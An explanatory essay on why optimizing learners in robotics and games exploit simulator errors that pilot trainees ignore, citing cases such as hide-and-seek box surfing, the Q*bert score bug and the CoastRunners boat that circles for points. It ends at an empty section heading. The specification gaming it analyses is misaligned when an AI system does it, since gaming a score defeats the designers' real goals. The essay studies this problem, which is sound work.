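# Why Optimizing Learners Exploit Simulator Errors That Human Trainees Ignore

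## Simulators, pilots in training and learning machines

A simulator is a device or computer program that reproduces the responses of a real system so that a trainee can practice on it. Edwin Link, whose family firm in New York State made player pianos and organs, put a flight trainer on sale in 1929. During the Second World War, some 500,000 Allied pilots trained on about 10,000 of his machines. By June 2018, 1,270 commercial airline simulators were in service worldwide. Pilots have learned useful things in these devices even though none behaves exactly like an aircraft and the early ones were little more than a mock cockpit on bellows.

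Robotics engineers now also use simulators to train programs that learn by trial and error, keeping whatever behavior earns a higher score. This method, reinforcement learning, has produced robots that walk and dance. It has also produced many programs that perform very well in simulation but fail on the real machine because they depend on a simulator error. A simulator error, also called an artifact or a glitch, is any point at which the simulator responds differently from the real system. Why do errors that rarely trouble human trainees cause so much trouble for these programs? And can tests of fidelity (how closely a simulator matches the real system) that regulators wrote for pilots give any protection when the trainee is such a program?

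### What a simulator computes

A physics simulator advances in small jumps of time. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, took apart the contact calculations in the main robot simulators and describe three jobs that the program does at every jump, or time step. It finds which objects are touching. It works out the forces at each contact. Then it updates all the speeds and positions, which engineers call integration. For a single object the update is school physics:

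new velocity = old velocity + (total force ÷ mass) × Δt

new position = old position + new velocity × Δt

Here Δt is the length of the time step. For a robot with many joints, a matrix replaces the single mass, but the scheme is the same. A flight simulator runs a similar loop 50 or 60 times a second and computes the forces with an aerodynamic model.

The finite time step introduces an error, since real forces change continuously and the formula holds them fixed during each step. In a simulator with steps of a hundredth of a second, a dropped ball falls 4.95 meters in the first second instead of 4.91, a difference too small to matter. But a robot's foot coming down at 2 meters per second moves 2 centimeters in one such step, so it can end the step inside the floor before the program registers a contact. Preventing this overlap entirely takes too much computation for robotics, according to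 Le Lidec and colleagues, so simulators add a corrective push that keeps the overlap from growing.

Contact forces are even harder to simulate. A hard floor pushes on a foot only while the two touch, and it never pulls. Friction can resist sliding only up to a limit, which is the pressing force times a friction coefficient. These laws are hard to solve because the force jumps abruptly when contact begins or sliding starts, so simulators solve simplified versions of them. One common shortcut replaces the circular limit on friction with a square one, which gives a foot up to 41% more grip along the diagonals than the real law allows. MuJoCo and Drake, two simulators widely used in robotics research, take another shortcut, which lets the floor push on a sliding foot that has not yet reached it. The distance at which this happens is the time step (Δt) × friction coefficient × sliding speed. With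 steps of a hundredth of a second, a coefficient of 0.8 and a slide of 1 meter per second, the distance is 8 millimeters. Smaller steps shrink the effect, and Le Lidec and colleagues report that people still dispute whether it matters for robots. But the error grows with sliding speed, so its size depends on what the robot does.

In some situations the laws do not determine a single answer, because several different sets of contact forces can produce the same motion, and the program has to pick one. MuJoCo gets a unique answer by making every contact slightly soft, by an amount for which Le Lidec and colleagues find no physical justification. Developers accept these flaws for the sake of speed. Treating bodies as perfectly rigid means each step takes a lot of computation, while treating them as springy requires very small steps. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021)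 describes three popular simulators as different compromises between the two.

Other errors come from what the designers left out. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator built from photographs of real buildings, in which a robot jumps between fixed viewpoints about 2.25 meters apart and there are no physical dynamics. Delay is a more common omission. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) notes that most simulators carry out commands instantly, whereas real motors and gears take time.

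Some simulators use a neural network instead of hand-written physics. Engineers train this network, called a learned simulator or world model, on recordings of the real system until it predicts what happens next. Its errors come from gaps in the recordings rather than shortcuts in the equations. More data and a larger network make those errors smaller, but none of these researchers says they disappear.

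### A pilot's session in the simulator

The current US rule on simulator courses for airline pilots is *Training courses using flight simulation training devices*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It requires at least four hours at the controls, with a briefing before and after, and a qualified instructor to run the course. The pilot either practices a set list of procedures and maneuvers or flies a realistic scenario with a full crew. The scenario covers the equivalent of two airline flight segments and includes abnormal and emergency situations that may occur in airline service.

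In *Upset Prevention and Recovery Training* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration says that instructors must study the limitations of the specific simulator they use and should learn to brief and debrief pilots on them. An upset is an unintended extreme attitude or an unsuitable speed. Instructors should also choose and check scenarios beforehand so that the exercise stays largely inside the validation envelope, the range of flight conditions in which data support the simulator's model. Where the simulator cannot reproduce something, such as the sustained accelerations of a real upset, the instructor explains how the airplane would differ. The pilot has no cumulative score to maximize and practices until the instructor judges the performance good enough against written criteria, such as recognizing the problem promptly and recovering without exceeding the airplane's limits.

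After simulator training, pilots fly the real aircraft. Under the eCFR, a pilot with suitable earlier jet experience may take the entire practical test for a new jet type in a high-grade simulator. Someone earning a first type rating that way must usually fly 25 hours in the real aircraft under a qualified captain before commanding it alone, as the pilots' association explains in AOPA's *Mentor Matters*. For airlines, Bury and Dragotta (2013), in *Legal interpretation regarding logging flight time towards the pilot operating experience requirements*, describe a similar requirement of 25 hours under a check pilot for initial training on jet airliners, within a total of at least 100 hours of airline flying to consolidate the new skills. The FAA lawyers read the rule strictly. On a sample round trip from San Francisco to Melbourne lasting 31 hours and 10 minutes, they counted only the 18 hours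 and 43 minutes that the pilot spent at the controls. Pilots therefore take any bad habits from the simulator into the real aircraft fairly soon, with an experienced pilot watching.

### A reinforcement learner's training run

Reinforcement learning has a small vocabulary, which Da and colleagues set out in the usual way. The state is the situation at a given moment, such as the position and speed of every joint of a robot. The action is what the learner does next. The simulator then produces a new state, following its transition rule, and the learner receives a reward, a number that scores the step. A policy is the rule by which the learner chooses an action in each situation. The return is the total reward over a run:

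return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number at or just below 1 that makes later rewards count for somewhat less. Training consists of changing the policy so that its average return goes up. An optimizing learner is any program that does this, changing its policy in whatever way raises its return in the simulator.

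In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, for example, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) taught a humanoid robot to walk by running thousands of simulated copies of it at once on a single graphics card. Every ten simulated seconds, each copy received a new target speed, sometimes zero so that the robot would also learn to stand. The reward had fewer than ten terms. It added points for matching the target speed and for each step without a fall, and subtracted points for a tilted torso, crossed feet or jerky commands. An episode lasted at most 20 simulated seconds and ended early if any part of the body except the feet touched the ground. The program then reset the robot and started a new episode, while the learning algorithm used the accumulated experience to adjust the policy. This process produced a walking policy in 15 minutes.

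Learning machines practice far more than any human can. Le Lidec and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning needs billions of calls to the simulator, equal to days or years of simulated time. If we assume 50 calls per simulated second, a 20-second episode uses 1,000 calls, so a billion calls make at least a million episodes. Each episode starts from a reset, and a fall only reduces the learner's reward.

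In the usual practice, which *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) describes (and criticizes on other grounds), engineers measure the robot's physical properties, train a policy in simulation, and run it on the real robot with no further learning. They compare its performance in simulation and on the robot, correct the simulator and train again. This often works. The policies of Seo and colleagues ran on physical robots, and one of them got a robot through a dance of more than two minutes. The real robot therefore acts as a check, much as the real aircraft does for a pilot. Before that check, however, no instructor tells the learner which parts of the simulator to distrust, and the engineers' intentions affect the policy only so far as the reward and the simulator express them.

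### The sim-to-real gap

A policy has two returns. Its simulated return is what it earns in the simulator, and its real return is what it would earn in reality under the same scoring. The sim-to-real gap is the difference:

G(policy) = simulated return − real return

Da et al. and Wong et al. both define the gap in this form, for any measure of performance in which higher is better, and require the same policy in both terms. The gap therefore depends on both the simulator and the policy, because simulator errors affect a policy only in its visited states, the situations it actually reaches.

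Suppose a cautious walk earns 90 points in simulation and 88 on the real robot, while an odd, skidding gait earns 130 in simulation and 60 on the robot. The same simulator overestimates the first gait by 2 points and the second by 70. An engineer who tested the simulator with the cautious walk would consider it very accurate, but a learner that sees only simulated scores would choose the skidding gait because it scores higher in simulation.

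A gap can have causes other than bad physics. Real cameras are noisier than simulated ones, for instance, and engineers sometimes compute the reward differently on hardware. To isolate the simulator's responses to actions, *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) models the simulator and the real environment as identical except for the transition rule, so states, actions and rewards all match. Under that assumption, any gap in average return must come from the simulator producing the wrong next state after some action. The gap can also be negative if the simulator is harsher than the real environment, in which case the average return is higher in reality than in simulation.

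### Exploiting an error, and what resembles it

A learner exploits a simulator error when training selects behavior that triggers the error because doing so raises the simulated return. The skidding gait qualifies if its high score depends on the error, so that repairing the error would lower the score, and if the gait survived training because of that score. Exploitation in this sense requires neither intention nor a representation of the difference between simulation and reality. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, write that such a learner is "free to exploit any infeasibility" during training and will use flawed physics if that improves its result. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, call the outcome "simulator exploitation".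 *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) also found it in a learned simulator, a network trained without any recordings of falls.

Negative training, in which a person learns a habit in a simulator that is wrong or dangerous in the real system, looks similar to simulator exploitation from the outside. *Simulation Can Be Habit Forming* (Ranaudo, 2018) describes the general mechanism, in which a habit from one setting carries over to another and interferes there. The FAA's term, negative transfer of training, is broader and also covers correct lessons that a pilot applies in the wrong place. Suppose a simulator recovers from a steep bank more readily than the airplane does. A pilot who practices the recovery there may learn to move the controls too gently, and the consequences could be as serious as those of a robot exploiting a simulator error. But the pilot picked up the error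 by chance while practicing a maneuver the instructor assigned, rather than by trying a million recoveries and keeping the one that worked best in the software. The FAA attributes past cases to instructors not knowing their simulator's limits, a problem that better instruction can fix.

A badly written reward is a different fault from a simulator error, though people often group the two together. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for minimizing visible clutter, which could lead it to hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. This could happen even if the tables and cabinets were simulated perfectly. The robot would hide clutter just as well in a real house and earn the same score, so the gap G would be close to zero even though the owner would be angry. The formula separates the two faults in principle, but in practice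 they mix because engineers tend to write rewards around what is easy to measure in the simulator. Da and colleagues warn that such rewards can miss situations that occur only in reality.

A strange solution that works can also be mistaken for one that exploits a simulator error. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo, which had trained partly by reinforcement learning, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder. Go players learn to play this kind of move, a shoulder hit, on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. David Silver, one of the program's creators, recalls in an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues that some players suspected the human operator had made a mistake. The move helped win the game, and professionals have since studied it. A simulator error could not have produced it, because a computer can apply the rules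 of Go exactly. A robot's odd gait is harder to judge, because the same search produces both gaits that rely on a flaw in the contact calculation and good ways to walk that nobody had thought of. To tell them apart, someone has to run the policy on the real robot, or at least in a simulator that does not share the suspected error.

### The argument in five premises

The case for treating optimizing learners differently from pilots rests on five claims.

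1. **Some simulator errors pay reward that reality would not.** Many errors do nothing for the score, and some lower it: a simulated motor that is weaker than the real one only makes the task harder. The argument needs just one error that pays, provided some policy can reach it.

2. **Maximizing simulated return drives a learner toward those errors.** Dann and colleagues write that a powerful optimizer will "inevitably" find them, and Muratore and colleagues say much the same of any optimization method. That is more than the argument requires. A learner may never stumble on a given error, or training may end first. The premise asserts a steady pressure in that direction, which grows more worrying as the search gets longer and better.

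3. **Nothing comparable drives a pilot in training.** The pilot has a few hours, an assigned maneuver, an instructor and a real aircraft to fly the following month. This is a claim about people and their circumstances, and it could fail. A trainee who cared only about a simulator score, and had unlimited attempts at it, might start to look like an optimizer.

4. **Simulator standards measure closeness in the maneuvers pilots fly.** Regulators compare a flight simulator with the aircraft at selected conditions, and they chose those conditions with human training in mind.

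5. **Closeness there does not limit error elsewhere.** A model can be 99% accurate on average, Dann and colleagues observe, and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy can learn to visit again and again. The FAA likewise cautions that a simulator may respond inaccurately well outside its validation envelope. A defender of the standards could reply that physics is mostly smooth, so a model that gets many maneuvers right is unlikely to be wildly wrong just beside them. That is reasonable for an airplane in ordinary flight. It is much less so for a foot striking a floor, and in either case the reply depends on an assumption about how fast errors can grow between the tested points, which the test results alone do not supply.

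If the premises hold, fidelity standards of this kind cannot by themselves bound the risk when the trainee is an optimizer, because they cannot guarantee a maximum for the finished policy's gap G. A simulator's passing its tests may be decent evidence that the gap will be tiny, but it does not rule out a large one.

The conclusion about learners does not strictly need the premise that pilots are under no pressure to seek out a simulator's flaws. The premise answers the most natural objection, that people have trained in flawed simulators for most of a century and have generally flown well afterwards. If the premise is true, their good record is evidence of how simulators behave in the situations pilots encounter, but very weak evidence of how they behave in others that a learner might find.

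## Documented cases of learners using simulator errors

The first premise, that some simulator errors give reward that reality would not, is the easiest of the five to support because there are dozens of documented cases. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many of them first-hand from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidate designs, discards the low scorers, makes slightly altered copies of the rest and repeats this for many generations. Such a program is an optimizing learner, although researchers in that field speak of fitness rather than return.

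### Errors in the time step

Some of the oldest cases come from Karl Sims, who in the early 1990s evolved the bodies and control networks of virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. When Sims rewarded them for swimming, some creatures twitched small parts of their bodies very fast and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds.

The cause was Euler's method, the simplest way to advance a simulation by one time step. In its plainest form, it differs from the update formulas given earlier by moving the body at its old velocity instead of its new one. The resulting error is easy to work out for a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring, whose energy ought to stay constant. Under Euler's method, each step multiplies that energy by

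1 + (2πf × Δt)²

where f is the number of bounces per second and Δt is the time step. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 0.4% in energy per step. One that bounces ten times a second gains about 39%. A swimming creature is more complicated than a weight on a spring, but Lehman and colleagues describe the same pattern: the method worked well for typical motion, and the errors piled up when the motion was fast. A twitching creature therefore got free energy from the arithmetic. Sims patched the fault, and his published simulator uses a more accurate method that estimates the error at each step and adjusts the step length to suit.

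Nick Cheney and colleagues ran into a related problem when they evolved soft robots, made of small flexible cells, to travel across the ground. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, assuming that small bodies are more stable. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, which made the time steps so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground between collision checks. The simulator's corrective push made the robots vibrate and drift quickly, using energy that had no physical source. The researchers raised the minimum number of cells, increased the damping at ground contact and changed how the program set the time step.

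### Errors in contact and movement

Sims's jumping creatures profited from a fault in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the program's response threw it into the air. Sims, in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, links to a video of outtakes that show this sort of cheating. A bug in a game engine called Torque had an equally odd effect in NERO, a 2005 video game in which players train robots that evolve while the game runs. Players put up walls so that the robots would learn to find a way around them. During development, the robots instead evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the vertical walls, and the developers had to close the loophole before the robots would walk around. (In Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation, simulated robots have gained from sliding along walls.)

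The best-known case of this kind is a game of hide-and-seek. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of simulated players by reinforcement learning at the AI company OpenAI. The hiders earned a point at every step when no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise, while the seekers' reward was the reverse. Nobody scored during the first 40% of each episode, when the seekers could not move and the hiders had time to prepare. The arena contained walls, boxes and ramps, and players could grab the movable objects or lock them in place, but they earned nothing directly for doing so. The strategies appeared in this order:

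| Strategy | Total episodes of training |
|---|---|
| Hiders build shelters out of boxes | about 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters | about 100 million |
| Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | about 110 million |
| Seekers "surf" to the shelters on top of boxes | about 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | after the surfing began |

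The researchers had expected the locked ramps to end the contest, but the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it across the arena. A real person cannot move a box this way, because someone who stands on a box and pulls at it has nothing outside the box to push against. In the simulator, a player moved by applying a force directly to its own body, whether or not it was touching the ground, so if it held the box it was standing on, the box moved with it.

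The contest continued without Baker and colleagues having to repair the movement rule, because the hiders learned to defend themselves by locking the boxes. But teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box, and the hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned this defense. Surfing appeared only after the seekers had trained for roughly 90 billion steps, at 240 steps per episode. A tester who had watched only the first 300 million episodes would have had no reason to suspect that the movement rule mattered.

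The best recent case on a physical robot comes from *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026), which presents a small four-legged robot and a MuJoCo simulation of it. The reward was the distance the robot moved in a chosen direction. In early experiments, the learner produced policies that jittered the robot's feet rapidly, which made the simulated robot slide forward and score well. The same jerky leg motions did not move the physical robot forward.

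To stop the simulated robot from sliding along the floor, Lupu and colleagues changed two MuJoCo settings that control how soft and how heavily damped contacts are. They then sent rapid commands to the simulated motors and checked that the robot no longer slid. They also slowed the motors' response in simulation, because the simulated controller reacted too aggressively to small errors and made the motion jerky. This case meets every part of the definition of exploitation, because the behavior earned a high simulated return, failed in reality, and lost its advantage when they changed the contact settings.

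The researchers then trained 2,304 policies in simulation and tested about ten on the physical robot for ten minutes each, choosing policies with simulated speeds from 13 to 23 centimeters per second. All the tested policies walked in the right direction, which is a good result for the repaired simulator. However, the fastest in simulation came only sixth on the real robot. Exploitation may not be the cause, since ordinary inaccuracies can also change the ranking, but the result casts doubt on using simulated scores to pick the best policy.

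### Errors in arithmetic and game logic

Some simulator errors don't involve physical laws. In 1997, the software engineering researcher Robert Feldt tried to evolve programs that stop a landing aircraft, a task described in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999). The aircraft hooks a cable on the runway, and every 10 meters the program sets how hard to brake the drums that let the cable out. The program receives penalty points if the aircraft does not stop within 335 meters, if the force in the cable exceeds 360 kilonewtons, if the pilot experiences more than 2.8 g, or if the load exceeds what the airframe can bear. A perfect program has a penalty of zero.

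Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but according to Lehman and colleagues, nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These programs created a force too large for the memory set aside to store it, so the number rolled over to zero, as a car's odometer does after its highest reading. The simulator then scored the landing as if it had put no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. But an aircraft arriving at 100 meters per second, the top of Feldt's range, must slow down at an average of about 1.5 g to stop in 335 meters. Feldt found the scores suspicious and checked the simulator after finding no bug in the evolutionary algorithm. The loophole was presumably gone by the time he analyzed 400 evolved programs for the 1999 paper, since many of those failed with heavy, fast aircraft.

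*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes an error that yielded even more points in Q\*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops on a pyramid of platforms. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to train a neural network, with the game score as the reward. One policy finished the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game did not advance to the second level. Instead, the platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before the time limit. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous record was about 24,000, and the game's counter, which only goes up to 99,999, rolled over many times. Even the developers of the original Q\*bert, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain it, and they reported the score instead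 of repairing the game.

### Missing physics

The computer scientist William Punch worked with physicists to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow molecule known as a buckyball. An evolutionary algorithm searched for arrangements with low energy under the physicists' well-vetted model of the forces between atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the model had not covered that case. The physicists patched the model to keep the atoms apart. The next run again produced excellent energies but broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

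The energy model was probably quite accurate for the arrangements of atoms that physicists study. Nobody checks a model on atoms that occupy the same point, because nobody would put them there, but a search that selects arrangements by energy alone can.

A robotic fish provides a more recent example, although a less conclusive one. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained a soft fish with a single motor to swim to a target. It lost points in proportion to its distance from the target, lost a few more for large commands and earned a bonus of 1,000 for arriving within 5 centimeters. Their simulator used a deliberately cheap model of water that leaves out the wake. The thrust depends only on how fast the tail is moving at that instant:

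thrust ∝ (stroke size × strokes per second)²

In the simulator, a tail that sweeps 10 centimeters once a second produces the same thrust as one that moves 1 centimeter ten times a second. Real fish depend on the swirling water that large strokes leave behind, so the two motions should produce different thrust in a pool. When the policy controlled the motor directly, it learned a small, fast flutter.

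Maloney and colleagues first tried two simple remedies. Limiting the motor speed only led the policy to make smaller, faster strokes, and smoothing the commands worked well when the fish swam forward but much less well when it reversed. They then had the policy adjust a rhythm generator that could not exceed a set frequency. They chose this limit to match the range over which they had fitted the water model to measurements, 1 to 4 strokes per second. In simulation, 97% of the tail's motion (measured by the power in its velocity) then fell below 4 strokes per second, compared with 44% for the unrestricted policy. In an outdoor pool, the physical robot came within 5 centimeters of the target in 11 of 22 undisturbed trials, and within 20 centimeters in 13.

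The researchers never ran the fluttering policy on the real fish. They had good physical reasons to expect it to fail, but they acknowledge that they cannot be sure. Its real return and its sim-to-real gap are therefore unknown. The experiment shows that the learner moved outside the range in which anyone had checked the simulator, but it doesn't show that this would have made the real fish perform worse.

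Learned simulators can also lack essential physics: those in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* almost never predicted a fall.

### Cases on the border of the definition

Several famous stories that people tell alongside these cases involve no simulator error. In one, Sims tried to evolve walkers and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The winners were tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some adding a somersault to travel further. A real tower would also pick up speed as it fell, so the error was in the reward rather than the simulator. Sims fixed it by letting each creature topple and settle before scoring began.

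Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He first rewarded the maximum height of their center of gravity, and some grew into tall towers that did not move. He then rewarded the height reached by the block that had started lowest. Evolution produced a long pole with a heavy head, which kicked its foot off the ground and flipped upside down. It scored almost ten times better than the earlier jumpers, and its movement was physically possible.

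OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a learner trained to play CoastRunners, a boat racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course rather than for making progress around it. The learner found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players. The game's rules allowed all of this, but the researchers had wrongly assumed that the score would reflect success in the race.

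In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) group simulator bugs and misspecified rewards together because both can lead to behavior that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their example of a simulator bug is a simulated walking robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that the real problem is the designer's false assumption about how the simulated world works, rather than the bug itself. Designers can make the same mistake about the real world. For example, a program that manages traffic might discover a security hole in the actual routing software. This is a fair point about designers, but the two faults still need different repairs. A more accurate simulator would have removed the sliding robot's advantage, but it would not have helped with the boat, whose reward was misspecified.

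The case of a robot arm with a disabled gripper is harder to classify. Researchers had used an evolutionary algorithm to find ways for the arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to be capable of little more than clumsy pushing. The algorithm found a fast sweep that struck the box against the fingers, forced them open and left the box firmly in their grip. Lehman and colleagues list this among the bugs, but only a trial on a physical arm could show whether the learner exploited a simulator error. It did if real fingers would lock or snap. But if a real gripper with its motor off would also give way, the simulator was correct, and the experimenters were mistaken about what they had disabled.

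In another experiment with a robot arm, in the 1990s, the simulator definitely had an error, but evolution did not exploit it. A bug had disabled the motor that turns the whole arm toward its target. Evolution took five times as long as it had before, and eventually found that the arm could turn itself by moving its elbow slowly one way and whipping it back. This error made the task harder, whereas a jittering Open Ant earned its score because of an error.

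Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit directly on a physical reconfigurable chip, without a simulator, until it could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, and because every score came from the real chip, there was no sim-to-real gap. However, the circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson switched off parts that had no connection to the main circuit, performance got worse, apparently because of subtle electromagnetic effects between them. Lupu and colleagues correctly point out that training on the physical robot rules out the exploitation of simulator errors, but Thompson's circuit shows that such training can still produce something that depends on the quirks of one machine.

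A program that learns the video game Q\*bert in order to play it has no second environment where its score could drop, so its gap is also zero. The bug counts as a simulator error only if one treats the game the designers intended as the real system. The same is true of NERO's walls and, to some extent, of hide-and-seek. These cases are good evidence that a search will find and use unintended responses in software, but weaker evidence about the losses that follow when a policy moves to a physical machine. The Open Ant is better evidence about those losses than all of these cases together.

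### What the anecdotes leave open

These cases establish the first premise, which is only that such errors exist. They provide almost no evidence of how common exploitation is, because neither collection includes a count of the training runs in which nothing strange happened. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they describe as a "greatest hits" collection. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020, including cases of bad reward design.

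Published cases probably overrepresent some kinds of exploitation and underrepresent others. Funny and baffling cases are more likely to be published, but researchers often treat exploitation as a nuisance, fix the bug and move on (some use it to find bugs). Lupu and colleagues call the experiments in which their robot jittered "unreported" and describe them mostly in supplementary material. Subtle cases may be missed altogether because, unlike a robot climbing a vertical wall, a gait that gets 3% of its speed from faulty friction looks like a slightly better gait.

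Q\*bert is a rare case with some data on how often learners exploit a bug. In their main comparison, Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran their algorithm on the game three times, for the equivalent of five hours each, and the scores indicate that only one run found the blinking platforms. They also ran a rival algorithm three times on the same budget, and its best average was 12,775, so none of those runs can have made much use of the bug. Even the successful policy scored low in 22 of its 30 test games, which differed only in their opening moves. The overall rate of one run in six describes one bug in one game, and it would be rash to apply it to a flight simulator or a robot.

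Researchers' general statements do not establish how often learners exploit simulator errors. Dann and colleagues claim that exploitation is inevitable, but they cite earlier work rather than a count of their own. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the hide-and-seek results that agents "quite often" exploit the environment or the physics engine in unintended ways. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, warns only that policies could score well by abusing modeling inaccuracies. People who train such programs have seen many runs, so their impressions deserve some weight, but "quite often" could mean one run in three or one in fifty.

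The details of these stories also need some caution, because many were published years after the events. Lehman and colleagues place Feldt's braking system on an aircraft carrier, while Feldt's own paper describes a runway. Accounts differ more seriously on a second Q\*bert trick, in which the player repeatedly jumps off the pyramid to lure an enemy to its death. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player loses a life but earns enough points to gain a new one, which would make the trick a legitimate use of the scoring rules. In the later collection by Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, the game fails to count the lost life because of a known bug, which would make the trick a simulator error.

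Most of the simulators involved were also simple, old or built for entertainment, so better ones might have had fewer errors for the learners to exploit. These cases cannot show whether that is true, because none of the simulators had passed the kind of fidelity tests that regulators require for pilot training.

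## Why maximizing simulated reward leads to simulator errors

A simulator error that increases reward does damage only if the learner finds it. The hide-and-seek players needed hundreds of millions of episodes to find theirs, and most of the Q\*bert runs apparently never found the blinking platforms. The second premise of the argument is that maximizing simulated return still pushes a learner toward such errors. The support for this premise is mostly arithmetic, and the experimental evidence is sparser and less direct.

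### Real return plus error

Rearranging the definition of the sim-to-real gap G gives

simulated return = real return + G

A policy's simulated reward is its real reward plus the simulator's error, and the learner is trained only on this sum. It can raise the sum with a policy that works better in reality or with one whose reward the simulator overestimates more, and training counts both gains equally.

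Suppose policy A has the highest simulated return of all, while policy B would earn the most in reality. A's simulated return is at least as high as B's, so

G(A) − G(B) ≥ real return of B − real return of A

If A beats another policy in the simulator but does worse in reality, the simulator must overrate A relative to that policy by at least as much as A falls short in reality. The skidding gait in the earlier example earned 28 points less than the cautious walk on the real robot, and the simulator overrated it by 68 points more than it overrated the walk. The problem comes from errors that differ between policies, and the inequality does not imply that the errors are large. A simulator that overrated every policy by 50 points would leave their order unchanged, and the learner would still pick the best one.

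According to the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), Koos and colleagues hypothesized in 2010 that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on phenomena that the simulator reproduces poorly. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) goes further and states that there is no reason to believe the best solutions in simulation will be the best in reality. That is too strong as a general rule, because a decent simulator gives some reason to believe it, though how much depends on how widely the errors vary and how many policies the learner compares.

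### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts have met the same problem in choosing between investments or projects. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) show that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average. This is because the option with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to have been overestimated. Their simplest example, quoted in the online article *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 too high.

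A learner compares far more than three policies. If they all have the same real return and their errors are independent, with the same bell curve as before, the expected error of the best-looking policy grows as follows:

| Policies compared | Expected error of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

The simulator is equally accurate in every row. A randomly picked policy has about a one in two million chance of an error above 4.9, but when a learner picks the best of a million policies, the expected error is about that large.

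The growth is slow, though. For N policies, the expected error never exceeds √(2 ln N) standard deviations, and going from a thousand policies to a million adds less than 2. An engineer who knew that a simulator's errors followed a bell curve could search a million policies and allow for a gap of about five standard deviations. Similar policies also tend to have similar errors, so a million slight variations on one gait amount to far fewer than a million independent draws.

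The example is also unfair to simulators in assuming that all policies are equally good. Real policies differ, and the search selects for real return as well as for error. Suppose real returns also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation τ, and are independent of the errors, whose standard deviation is σ. Then

expected error of the winner = m × σ² ÷ √(σ² + τ²)

where m is the number from the table. If real returns vary as much as errors do (τ = σ = 1), the best-looking of a million policies has an expected error of just under 3.5, and its real return is better than average by the same amount. If real returns vary three times as much as errors, the expected error falls to 1.5 and the real improvement is nearly 14. Smith and Winkler also found that expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart. That result survived Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction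 to*, their own paper, which replaced some of their original figures because the simulation model behind them contained an error.

Most ways of moving a robot's legs make it fall over, both in reality and in any reasonable simulator. Early in training, the differences between policies are much larger than the simulator's errors, so almost any increase in score is a real improvement. This is probably much of the reason why training in imperfect simulators works as often as it does. Later, when the remaining policies all walk well, the real differences between them are small, and the errors have more effect on which policy scores highest.

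The assumption that errors follow a bell curve is the one most likely to fail. A bell curve makes very large errors almost impossible, but a bug can add any amount to the simulated reward. A robot's motors and weight limit its real speed, but nothing similar limits the speed it can gain from a fault in the simulator's contact code. When real returns are limited and errors are not, a long enough search will find scores that consist mostly of error.

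### Simulation optimization bias

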